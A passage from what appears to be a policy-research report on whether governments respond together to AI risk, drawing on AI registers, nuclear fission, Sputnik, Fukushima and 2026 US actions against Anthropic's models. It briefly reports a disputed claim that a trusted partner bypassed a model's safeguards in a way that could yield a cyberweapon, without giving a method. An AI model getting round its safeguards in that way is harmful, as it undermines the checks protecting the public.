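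The institutes also do different work. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the South Korean institute's remit includes loss of control over AI, while the American centre focuses mainly on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The fact that two governments each have an institute therefore doesn't mean that both are preparing for loss of control.

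### Four weeks of DeepSeek restrictions

The fastest wave began when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and its free chatbot app became very popular within days. On January 30, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Taiwan told government agencies not to use DeepSeek on January 31, and Australia banned it from government devices on February 4. Several South Korean ministries blocked it that same week, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the app on February 15.

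This looks mostly like a common shock. The governments acted within days of one another, through different agencies and on different legal grounds, using powers they already had. Each restriction probably made the next easier to defend, but governments hardly had time to learn whether the earlier ones had worked.

The same Italian authority had blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, but other Western governments did not follow. One obvious difference in 2025 was that the app was Chinese. Australia and Taiwan had already banned TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, from official devices, so they distrusted Chinese apps and had a procedure for restricting them. The 2025 restrictions are weak evidence of how governments will respond to advanced AI, because they were based on the fear that user data would reach the Chinese state, a fear that would apply equally to an app with no AI in it.

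### How to tell copying from parallel invention

Some governments publish registers of the AI systems their agencies use. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, tested whether the designers of these registers had copied one another. They recorded which of 23 kinds of information each register included. They then measured the similarity of two registers by dividing the number of kinds that both included by the number that at least one included, which gives 0 if the registers have nothing in common and 1 if they match completely.

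Das and Guha compared 120 pairs of registers and found an average similarity of 0.53, with no clear regional groups overall. Chile's and Colombia's registers were the most alike, at 0.85, which might suggest copying between nearby countries. The next most similar pair, at 0.83, was Mexico's register and a transnational one covering Europe.

If designers copy recent examples, registers that appear at about the same time should be more alike. Pairs launched within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for pairs launched further apart. To see whether chance could explain the gap, Das and Guha repeatedly shuffled the launch dates among the registers. About 18% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large, so the difference is not statistically significant. This doesn't exclude copying, because the 120 pairs come from only 16 registers, and designers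 of a later register might copy the oldest one instead of the newest.

Das and Guha conclude that similarity alone can't establish borrowing. A researcher would need evidence of contact, such as a shared template, technical assistance, membership of the same professional network, or officials' accounts of why they chose a design.

Shared features can also be evidence of copying if they are rare. Every register names the system and the organization responsible for it, but a register would be useless without that information, so this overlap is not evidence of copying. Descriptions appear in 14 of the 16 registers, and at that rate two designers working independently would both include one about 77% of the time. Information about risks appears in only two registers, which lowers the figure to about 1.6%. If two registers shared several rare features, that would be strong evidence of copying.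 Only France, the Netherlands and the United States have more than one of the rarest features (risks, legal basis, external evaluation and a way to appeal), and no two of them share more than one. This looks more like three governments choosing features for themselves than copying a single design.

The 68 strategies that mention ethical AI are weak evidence of copying, because almost anyone writing about AI in these years would have mentioned ethics. The shared use of the name "AI Safety Institute" and the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is stronger evidence, because several governments are much less likely to have chosen these independently.

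### Correlation at each level of seriousness

The eight governments that Prabhakar and colleagues compared show how quickly joint action becomes rarer as the cost rises.

| Measure in place by August 2026 | Governments (of 8) | Pairs in which both had it (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy or national plan | 8 | 28 |
| General AI law | 3 | 3 |
| Legal duties specific to the most powerful models | 2 | 1 |

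The three general laws are those of the EU, South Korea and Japan, and only the first two single out the most powerful models. Prabhakar and colleagues chose the eight partly because their approaches differ, so the table may exaggerate the drop. But a broader sample shows a similar drop. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, assessed how ready 24 countries were to handle frontier AI. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organization, but fewer than 30% (at most seven) had stable arrangements for controlling how AI is deployed or for reporting incidents.

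These figures partly reflect how common each measure is, so they don't give ρ directly. Where all eight governments have a strategy, ρ can't be calculated because there is no variation.

The timing of the strategies is more informative. No government had a national AI strategy before 2017, and by the end of 2020 there were 49. Governments published them at a steady pace rather than all at once, but their decisions were still highly correlated, because the first three strategies were good evidence that many more would follow. Institutes spread in a similar way among a smaller group of countries, until their names and tasks began to diverge.

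The timing of costly measures suggests the opposite. In January 2025, South Korea enacted its AI law and Trump revoked the American order on AI safety, so two allies moved in opposite directions. Japan then chose a law without fines, and the EU delayed part of its own. There are too few laws to estimate ρ, but it seems to be much lower for binding limits than for strategies, and competition may even make it negative for some pairs of countries. A forecaster who estimated ρ from the spread of strategies would therefore overestimate the chance that several governments will bind their AI companies at the same time.

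## What past technology races show

National AI strategies are less than ten years old, too new to show how governments behave once one of them gets far ahead. Among older technologies, nuclear fission (the splitting of heavy atoms) is the most useful comparison, because several governments learned of it from the same scientific journals and historians have since read many of those governments' secret papers.

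### Five governments hear about fission

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found the first evidence of fission in December 1938 and published it the next month. Within weeks, physicists confirmed that a uranium atom releases two or three neutrons when it splits. Those neutrons can split other atoms, so a chain reaction might be possible, either slow enough to supply power or fast enough to explode. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of reactions to the discovery during 1939, fission's promise as an energy source was clear almost at once.

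| Government | First official work on fission | First large commitment to a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | April 1939 | None |
| Britain | 1939 | Approved in 1941, own programme from 1947 |
| United States | October 1939 | 1942 |
| Soviet Union | 1940 | August 1945 |
| Japan | April 1941 | None |

All five governments had started some official work within about 27 months of the publication. In each country, scientists took the news to officials. In Germany this happened twice in one month, as Reed recounts in *Piles of piles* (2020). A physicist in Göttingen wrote to the education ministry, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the War Office, and the official who took up the first letter didn't know about the second. In Britain, physicists worried that Germany might get uranium from the Belgian Congo. The government's scientific adviser, Henry Tizard, put the odds against a bomb at 100,000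 to 1, but the government still ordered experiments.

American scientists first approached the Army and Navy about uranium research, but neither gave them money (Department of Energy, *Committee on Uranium*). They then went to President Roosevelt with Albert Einstein's help, and a government committee first met on October 21, 1939 (Department of Energy, *Early Uranium Research (1939-1941)*). The Soviet Union set up a uranium commission in 1940. In Japan, the physicist Yoshio Nishina met a general by chance on a train in the summer of 1940 and told him about the possibility of a bomb. The Japanese army's project formally began in April 1941.

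This was a common shock, and the journals prolonged it for more than a year. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, published a method for calculating the smallest amount of uranium that could explode, though he had wondered whether publishing it was wise. He and Otto Frisch, a fellow refugee, used it to show the British government that a bomb would need kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235, rather than the tons estimated earlier. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used the same paper to arrive at ten kilograms. The historian David Holloway describes their work in *David Holloway’s Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

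Early interest cost governments very little. The American government first spent $6,000, in February 1940, according to *The Manhattan Project*, and Britain gave each of four universities a few thousand pounds. These sums would hardly count as a serious response, but they paid for information, and governments responded to that information very differently.

### One report, two capitals

The British government asked a group of physicists, the MAUD Committee, to check Frisch and Peierls's argument. In July 1941 the committee reported that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb, and that producing it would take two or three years. Winston Churchill approved a bomb project based on this report.

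Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, briefed Roosevelt on the report on October 9, and Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research. A Soviet spy sent a copy to Moscow the same month, but nobody there acted on it. Holloway explains that the German army was approaching Moscow, so a weapon that might be ready in three years was no help. He adds that Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, thought the material from British spies was suspiciously good and might be a trap.

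Roosevelt had authorized only research. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* reports that in November 1941 an American committee estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50–100 million. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, and on January 19, 1942, Roosevelt returned the committee's findings to Bush with a handwritten "OK". By then, officials feared that Germany was ahead. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, eventually cost about $1.2 billion, at least twelve times the estimate.

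Germany was scaling back its uranium work as the United States expanded its own. On December 5, 1941, the German army's head of research told the institutes that the work could be justified only if it was certain to be useful in the foreseeable future. On December 16, a conference in Washington approved Bush's expanded organization. Reed notes that a German conference on the same day led the army to cut its funding and give up control of the project.

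In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) conclude that Germany never began a bomb programme. They put the budget of its whole wartime nuclear effort at 10 million marks, or about $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate. The American project cost $2 billion. The historian Mark Walker disagrees with them about the German scientists, who he thinks did as much as their resources allowed, but he agrees that the state never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

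Lack of money doesn't explain Germany's choice not to pursue an atomic bomb on a large scale. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist on the project, met the armaments minister, Albert Speer. The scientists told Speer that a bomb was possible in principle but unrealistic in the time available. Heisenberg asked for modest funds, which Speer granted (*Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*). Speer then backed the V-2 rocket, which cost 2 billion marks. Popp and colleagues estimate that this burdened the German economy about as much as the atomic bomb burdened the American one.

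After ten meetings between July 1942 and March 1943, the Japanese navy's experts similarly concluded that even the United States would struggle to build an atomic bomb in time to affect the war. The navy turned to radar, while the army continued a small laboratory project.

By the summer of 1945 all five governments had looked into building an atomic bomb, but only the United States had funded one on an industrial scale. Britain had decided to build one but had moved much of its work into the American project. The two governments that committed to a bomb were allies who shared their evidence. An observer who knew that one government had made a large commitment could have inferred almost nothing about whether its enemy had done the same.

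### Silence, spies and Hiroshima

As governments realized that fission might matter in war, their scientists stopped publishing on it. Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist in the Soviet air force, noticed that American, British and German journals no longer mentioned the subject. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging action (Pais, 1990, *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*).

Flyorov's inference was sound. Suppose he had beforehand put the chance of secret foreign work at 20%. If such work existed, the journals would be silent. If it didn't, there was perhaps a 10% chance they would be silent anyway because physicists had lost interest in fission, the most exciting discovery in their field. Silence would then raise the chance of secret work to about 71%. But Flyorov could not infer the scale of the work from it. German journals were as silent as American ones, though the German effort would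 become a small research project and the American one the largest scientific undertaking up to that time.

It isn't clear how much the letter mattered. Pais cites Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb and thought the letter may have played some role. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg attribute the Kremlin's new interest to secret reports about Britain and the United States. Holloway points to information about German work that reached Stalin by another route shortly before he ordered a project on September 28, 1942. If Holloway is right, Stalin was responding partly to a German effort that the army had decided to cut back nine months earlier.

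The Soviet project grew slowly even after that. It employed perhaps 1,000 people early in 1945. By then Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, was passing on information about plutonium. Yet in May Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, asked for only about 400 more people at Kurchatov's laboratory.

The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. Two weeks later Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme in some way, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

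Hiroshima showed Stalin how destructive the bomb was and that the Americans would use it. He learned little from it about whether a bomb was possible, because he had known about the American one for years. The end of the war also freed people and money, which makes it harder to say how much of the change was due to Hiroshima. But Germany had surrendered in May, and the request Stalin received that month was still for a laboratory project, which suggests that the bombing made most of the difference.

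Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947. Its ministers feared that Britain would lose its great-power status and that the United States, which had stopped sharing its nuclear technology, would return to isolationism. The American success had prompted Britain, an ally, to act much as it had prompted the Soviet Union, a rival. Germany and Japan were under occupation, so Britain and the Soviet Union were the only other governments of the original five still free to follow the American example, and both had done so within 18 months.

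### How far the bomb spread

Political scientists have since tested what makes other states seek nuclear weapons. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) divided the process into three steps. A state explores nuclear weapons when it seriously considers building them, for example by authorizing research into the option. It pursues them when its leaders decide to build them or it develops technology with no other use. It acquires them when it tests a device or has a complete weapon. Singh and Way then used hazard models, like those in studies of policy diffusion, to estimate what made each step more likely.

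Few states have acquired nuclear weapons. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), Philipp Bleek counted about 30 states that had at least explored them, fewer than 20 that had pursued them and ten, about 5% of the world's states, that had acquired them. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s.

Singh and Way found that states in long-running rivalries or frequent military disputes were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and that states under a great power's protection were less likely to. But a rivalry can be dangerous whether or not the rival has a nuclear programme. Jo and Gartzke's *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007) considered conventional and nuclear threats separately. It found that a threatening conventional balance made a nuclear programme more likely, but found no clear sign that a rival's nuclear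 weapons did.

This seems to conflict with the list of nuclear powers. Seven of the ten (all except the United States, Israel and South Africa) acquired nuclear weapons after a rival had tested a nuclear device. But to know how much a rival's bomb raises the chance of a response, we also have to count the states that faced such a rival and didn't build a bomb, including West Germany, Japan, South Korea, Egypt and Cuba.

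In *Nuclear Dominoes*, Miller (2014) offers a way to reconcile the two. He argues that China's first test in 1964 pushed several of its neighbours towards the bomb, but that American pressure and protection held most of them back. If so, statistical studies will understate the effect of a rival's weapons, because their data show that Japan and Taiwan didn't build a bomb after the Chinese test, but not what would have happened without American involvement.

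Researchers have not agreed on how much a rival's programme raises the chance of a response, and ten acquisitions may be too few to estimate it. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, criticized statistical studies of proliferation for relying on disputed dates and ambiguous definitions. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, found that most proposed causes did little to help models predict cases they had not already used. Still, the record contradicts the expectation that one bomb leads to many. A rival's success seems to matter a lot to a few capable states without powerful protectors, and much less to other states.

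### Satellites, germs and nanotechnology

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. Both superpowers had announced plans for satellites in 1955, so American officials knew a launch was coming. The public reaction surprised them more than the satellite did. Within a year the United States had launched its own satellite, founded NASA and passed a law to fund science education.

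Kennedy proposed the largest commitment of the space race, a Moon landing, in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. By 1966 NASA was receiving more than 4% of the federal budget. Soviet leaders didn't approve a landing programme until August 1964. France didn't launch a satellite until 1965, Japan and China until 1970, and Britain until 1971, and none of them tried to send people to the Moon in those years. The space race was therefore between two governments, which decided on a Moon landing more than three years apart.

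Sputnik was at least a real achievement. Governments have also started biological weapons programmes because of enemy programmes that didn't exist. During the Second World War, Britain, Canada and the United States worked on such weapons largely because they feared a German attack. Hitler had in fact forbidden offensive work, and Allied investigators found little of it after the war, as historians describe in Geissler and van Courtland Moon's *Biological and Toxin Weapons* (1999). (Japan did have a large programme and used it in China.)

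The same mistake recurred after President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes a widespread Soviet belief that the American renunciation was a trick. The United States may have encouraged this belief, since according to Garthoff's *Polyakov's Run* (2000), American intelligence had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme. The United States had in fact ended its programme, but without inspections it could not prove this to the Soviet Union.

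Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, led to a much wider and milder response. President Clinton announced a national programme in January 2000, and within about five years more than 60 countries had begun some kind of national activity. Mihail Roco, who helped design the American programme, estimated that annual government spending worldwide rose from about $430 million in 1997 to about $4 billion in 2005.

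By Roco's figures, spending had already nearly doubled between 1997 and 2000, so the American announcement cannot account for all of the growth. Shared scientific progress must explain part of it. The programmes also provide little evidence of how governments respond to danger. The engineer Eric Drexler had warned in 1986 that self-copying machines might get out of control, but governments mostly funded materials, electronics and medicine. They agreed that the field was commercially important and largely ignored the idea that it might be catastrophic, much as most governments do in their national AI strategies.

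These races differed in how much they cost to enter. Dozens of governments could afford a nanotechnology programme, but very few could afford an atomic bomb or a Moon landing.

### How one programme leads to another

A race develops through a repeated cycle. One government does something that another can observe or guess at. The second decides what this means and responds with an effort of its own, which the first must then interpret.

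Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician, described arms races with equations. In a simplified version, each of two governments spends 10 units a year for its own reasons, plus half of what it believes the other spends. If both have accurate information, each government's spending settles at 20 units a year, because 10 + ½ × 20 = 20.

If each government overestimates the other's spending by 50%, spending settles at 40 units each, twice as much as when both estimates are accurate. If each believes the other is spending double the true amount, spending keeps rising until one of them runs out of money. If only one government overestimates by 50%, it spends 28 units and the better-informed one spends 24, so a rival's mistake can lead even an accurate government to spend more.

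Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely, as both sides showed in the fission case. Heisenberg wrote after the war that German interest had followed news of American military funding for atomic research. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* points out that it is unclear what news this could have been, because the American government had not funded a bomb before the war and its armed forces had turned the physicists down. American officials feared losing a race to a German bomb programme that never started.

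Their fear was reasonable, though. Popp and colleagues estimate that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940. In 1941 the Americans knew that Germany had excellent physicists and had taken an early interest, but they could not tell that the German army was losing interest. When an enemy's success would be disastrous, a government may reasonably act on a threat that probably isn't real.

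Errors can also slow a race. The Japanese navy underestimated American industry and gave up on building an atomic bomb, while Beria's suspicion of accurate intelligence helped delay the Soviet project by almost a year. Misjudgement is less likely to have this effect after a demonstration as public as Hiroshima or Sputnik, because everyone has seen that the technology works.

Two governments may interpret the same event differently even when the facts are clear. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, alarmed the Americans, who thought it had come remarkably soon, and the United States responded with a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The test was late by Soviet standards, since Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947.

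Openness doesn't always stop the cycle either. Some scientists, including the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, wanted the Allies to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it. Holloway thinks telling him might have made later relations less hostile. But Stalin would still have wanted his own bomb, and he might have taken a bare announcement as a threat, because it would have shown that the Americans had a weapon he lacked.

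### Would it be safer if governments ignored AI?

In a 2014 online discussion of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of machines far more capable than people, one participant suggested that powerful states might not be taking superintelligence seriously, and that this might be the best position for them to take. The participant argued that a government that saw its military and economic value, but not how hard it would be to control, would have every reason to race to build it first. An international ban would help little, in the participant's view, because states could sign it and then work in secret, with just some computers and researchers in a basement rather than conspicuous factories.

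The fission case partly supports the argument. The world was lucky that the German army lost interest in uranium in 1941 and that Hitler did not pay more attention to it. The economist James Miller gives an example of two militaries that race even though both understand the danger, which suggests that the argument may even be too optimistic.

On the other hand, attention alone didn't start a race among the five governments. All of them investigated fission, and two then dropped the idea of a wartime bomb. The American success set off the Soviet crash programme, and Stalin's earlier neglect did nothing to prevent it. Such inattention can end suddenly, and the government must then respond in a hurry, knowing little about the risks or its rivals' intentions.

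The most important difference between fission and AI is that AI will keep advancing even if governments ignore it, because private companies are already competing to build more powerful systems. Only a government could have paid for Oak Ridge, so if all governments had ignored fission, there would have been no bomb for a long time.

Suppose competition between companies carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if governments ignore AI. Suppose also that a race between governments would raise the risk to 30%, joint restraint would cut it to 5%, and government attention that led to neither would leave it unchanged. Restraint would then lower the risk by 15 percentage points and a race would raise it by 10, so attention would reduce the risk on average if restraint were more than two-thirds as likely as a race. If the companies alone carried a risk of only 10%, restraint would have to be more than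 four times as likely as a race. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the argument for inattention depends on the risk from companies alone and on how likely restraint is compared with a race. The argument was stronger in 2014, when companies were much further from building anything dangerous.

The claim about basements is also weaker now. Training the most capable models takes large data centres full of specialized chips, which are much easier to find than a few researchers. Secret development is still possible, particularly for work that needs less computing power, but at the largest scale it is harder than the claim implied.

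The best reply to the worry about attention without understanding is that governments have already noticed AI's power. By late 2026 the American and Chinese leaders were discussing AI with each other, and the White House had published a plan to win what it saw as a race. Keeping governments ignorant of AI's dangers would now leave them with exactly the partial understanding that causes the worry. The worry is therefore a reason to explain the dangers better, and to help governments see what their rivals are really doing.

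Another reply in the same 2014 discussion was that people had dismissed policy as too hard without comparing it with the alternatives. If the alternative is to solve the technical problem of control before anyone builds a dangerous system, an international agreement may not be harder.

### Famous races and forgotten ones

Fission and Sputnik are well known partly because more than one government took part. Suppose that in 100 cases where one state led in some technology, a rival matched its effort 20 times. If historians and the public remember 90% of the races and 10% of the other cases, they will remember 18 races and eight other cases. Races will then make up 69% of the remembered cases, though they were only 20% of all 100.

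Some less famous cases ended differently. In December 1958, *Aviation Week* falsely reported that the Soviet Union was flying a nuclear-powered bomber. Supporters of a similar American aircraft used the report to ask for more money, but President Eisenhower was sceptical, and Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961. No race followed because American leaders interpreted the alarming report cautiously.

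An earlier AI race began in 1982, when Japan launched its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason. Within about two years, Britain, the United States and the European Community had all started large computing programmes, partly in response. The Japanese project disappointed its backers, and the fear of Japanese dominance faded. The episode is good evidence that governments will match a rival's AI programme before anyone knows whether it will succeed, at least when matching it costs hundreds of millions of dollars rather than billions.

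Private companies lead AI development, which limits the comparison with all these cases. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways listed roughly 27 important technologies since 1880, and the American government controlled fewer than a third of them, so the Manhattan Project was not typical. In 1942 Roosevelt could decide how fast the American bomb would advance. A president who wanted to speed up AI might only need to leave companies alone, but one who wanted to slow it would have to restrain companies that have their own investors, customers and competitors.

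Because companies lead AI development, the first public sign of an advance is often a product that all governments see on the same day and most can buy, whereas no government could buy an atomic bomb in 1945. A government that can rent the best foreign system has less reason to build its own, as long as it trusts the supplier and the supplier's government to keep selling. If it loses that trust, its position will be much more like Britain's in 1947, when Britain decided to build its own bomb.

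## Why governments facing the same facts respond differently

Two governments can accept the same evidence about AI risk and still respond in opposite ways, because limiting AI would cost one more than the other. Suppose both accept that there is a 5% chance of an AI disaster, which each would count as a $1 trillion loss. Limits on AI companies that removed this risk would be worth $50 billion to each government. If those limits cost one government $10 billion and the other, which is home to the companies, $200 billion, only the first will want them. If new evidence raised the chance to 30%, the limits would be worth $300 billion to each, and both would want them.

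Besides facing different costs, governments may respond differently because they rely on one another to act, compete for the same companies, change leadership at different times, or set their policies in opposition to a rival's.

### Leaving the work to another government

A government free-rides when it benefits from another's effort without contributing. How tempting this is depends on the task. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished "best-shot" problems, where only the largest single effort affects the outcome, from "weakest-link" problems, where only the smallest does.

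Finding a dangerous flaw in an AI model used worldwide is close to a best-shot problem, because one good team is enough. Suppose the discovery is worth 10 units to each of two governments and the search costs 4. Compared with no search at all, a government gains 6 if it searches alone and 10 if only the other government searches. So exactly one of them will search, and if each is equally likely to be the one, the correlation between their decisions is −1.

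A limit on how powerful AI may become is more like a weakest-link problem, because the dangerous system could come from whichever country has the loosest limit. If only one of two governments adopts a limit, it gives little protection, so the two should tend to act together or not at all.

Governments can already free-ride on some AI testing. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its most powerful model, Mythos 5. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Other countries where people used Fable benefited from those tests without paying for them. This doesn't show that any government did less as a result, and a government that did would have little reason to admit it. Governments are similarly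 tempted to free-ride on climate policy, yet Melnick found that countries' climate policies tend to strengthen together.

Free-riding also requires the government doing the work to share the benefits. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the American arrangements for testing models before release prevent companies from sharing those models with other governments. If they do, those governments will have to rely on the US government's judgement or wait for the public release.

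### Attracting companies with lighter rules

Japan's lenient AI law suggests that governments may also compete for companies when other countries' rules are strict. Small countries have the most to gain from this. If a country with 1% of the world's AI investment could attract 5% of everyone else's by adopting lighter rules, its share would rise to about 6%, six times what it had. A country with half the world's investment would go only from 50% to 52.5% by doing the same. Both would expose their whole populations to any harm the lighter rules allowed. So if the large economies adopt strict rules together, some small ones will be tempted to adopt lighter ones.

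Competition between large economies is more likely to make their governments loosen rules together. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, suggest that American deregulation in 2025 may have contributed to the delays in Europe's AI rules. They mention this in passing in a study of scientific collaboration and don't test it, but it fits European firms' complaints about falling behind. If they are right, American and European decisions would be positively correlated, with both sides regulating less.

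Competition should also affect some rules more than others. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell models in Europe wherever they are based, so a company can't escape it by moving its researchers. But a limit on training applies where the data centre is, so a company can avoid it by building its next data centre elsewhere. Governments may therefore find it easier to keep similar rules for AI products than similar limits on AI development.

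### Elections and rivals

A warning has little effect on a government whose leaders are unwilling to act on it. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance that AI's dangers become plain, but this time each government then responds only if a receptive party is in power, which has a 50% chance of being true in each country. If that chance doesn't depend on who governs the other countries, the chance that five governments all respond is 0.6%, compared with 20% if all five were certain to have receptive leaders.

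Institutions determine how much a change of government affects AI policy. An American president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature. Donald Trump cancelled Joe Biden's AI order on the day he returned to office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. Repealing the EU's AI Act would take a majority in the European Parliament and the agreement of most member states. In China, Xi Jinping has led the Communist Party since 2012, so policy usually changes because the same leaders have changed their minds.

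Rivalry can make governments act at the same time and still disagree. The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, and China published a plan for global AI governance three days later. Graham Brookie writes in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* that the timing was "no coincidence". The article contrasts China's emphasis on sovereignty and state-led development with America's emphasis on private enterprise and alliances among democracies. An observer who knew about one plan would have had good reason to expect a different plan from the other government.

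### After Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, and three of them melted down. Governments around the world learned of the accident within hours, making it an unusually clear common shock, but they responded very differently.

| Country | Position before the accident | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Had extended its reactors' working lives in 2010 | Closed 8 of 17 reactors at once and the last in 2023 |
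| Switzerland | Was considering new reactors | Decided to build no more, but kept its five running |
| Italy | Wanted to build reactors again, having closed its old ones by 1990 | Dropped the plan after a referendum in June 2011 |
| Japan | Wanted more reactors | Planned a phase-out in 2012, which the next government dropped |
| Britain | Wanted new reactors | Kept its plans, with minor changes to regulation |
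| China | Had the world's largest construction programme | Paused approvals, then resumed them |

Governments agreed much more about the less costly measures. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) found that countries thoroughly reassessed the safety of all operating plants and that safety requirements generally rose worldwide, while national policies on whether to have nuclear power varied. Researchers would therefore find a common response to the accident if they measured only the safety checks, but a response from only a few governments if they measured only the closures.

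After the accident, most governments did what they had already planned. The Council on Foreign Relations, citing a 2017 report, concludes that countries already planning to phase out nuclear power largely did so, and that countries committed to expanding it largely kept expanding. The accident may still have shifted opinion in all of them. Suppose closing reactors takes 50 points of political support, five countries start with 45, 40, 20, 10 and 5, and the accident adds 10 to each. Only the first two will close their reactors, although opinion has shifted equally in all five.

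Germany fits this account better than its sudden reversal suggests. In 2002, an earlier government passed a law that would have closed the last reactor in about 2022. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then abandoned the extension after Fukushima and set 2022 as the final date. This reversed the 2010 decision but returned Germany to its 2002 timetable. How much of the phase-out a researcher attributes to Fukushima therefore depends on whether the comparison starts in 2002 or 2010.

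Prior plans don't fully explain governments' responses, since Switzerland and Italy both changed theirs. *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi et al., 2018) compared 12 established democracies over the two years after the accident, using news reports, opinion surveys, parliamentary records and newspaper editorials. It suggests, as a hypothesis for future research, that a disaster is more likely to change policy when opponents of the existing policy mobilise intensely. This may not apply to countries such as China, where the state restricts protest, but it fits Germany, which had had an anti-nuclear movement since the early 1970s and a Green party that gained from the accident in a state election 16 days later.

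Even suffering a disaster directly doesn't determine how a country responds, as Japan showed after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. In September 2012 its government planned to close all its reactors by the end of the 2030s, but that December it lost an election to a party that supported nuclear power. By 2021 nine reactors had restarted, and the official plan was for nuclear power to supply 20–22% of electricity by 2030. Japan imports most of its fuel, so closing reactors permanently would have been expensive.

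Organised opposition to advanced AI is decades younger than Germany's anti-nuclear movement was in 2011. If Bernardi and colleagues are right, an AI accident might lead many governments to order safety reviews but few to restrict their own companies, unless that opposition grows first.

### The United States in 2026

Until spring 2026, the Trump administration had mostly tried to remove obstacles to AI development. AEI, an American think tank, dates the change in approach to early April, when Anthropic unveiled the first version of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Officials drafted an executive order on testing such models. Trump withdrew an early version amid concerns that it could make the United States less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, and signed a revised one on June 2.

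The US order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. A clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

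The Congressional Research Service points out that the arrangement could miss models whose developers decline to take part. It also sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making systems act on human values, to security against threats like cyberattacks. Even so, some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had cancelled. Mythos had moved his administration partly back towards an approach it disliked.

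Ten days later, on the afternoon of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the department was probably relying on export control law, which lets it require a licence by letter, immediately and without public consultation. The government had used this power to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

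It was unclear whether the law covered using a model over the internet. Such use may not count as an export, because the model never leaves the company's servers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to cover this kind of remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law did.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards with a technique that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

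The seriousness of this response depends partly on its motive. If officials believed Sacks's account, they placed a costly, binding restriction on a leading American company because its model was too dangerous. That easily meets this report's definition of a serious response. But Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. It had also been fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. To the extent that the order was a punishment, it is weak evidence of how the government would treat a dangerous model from a company it liked.

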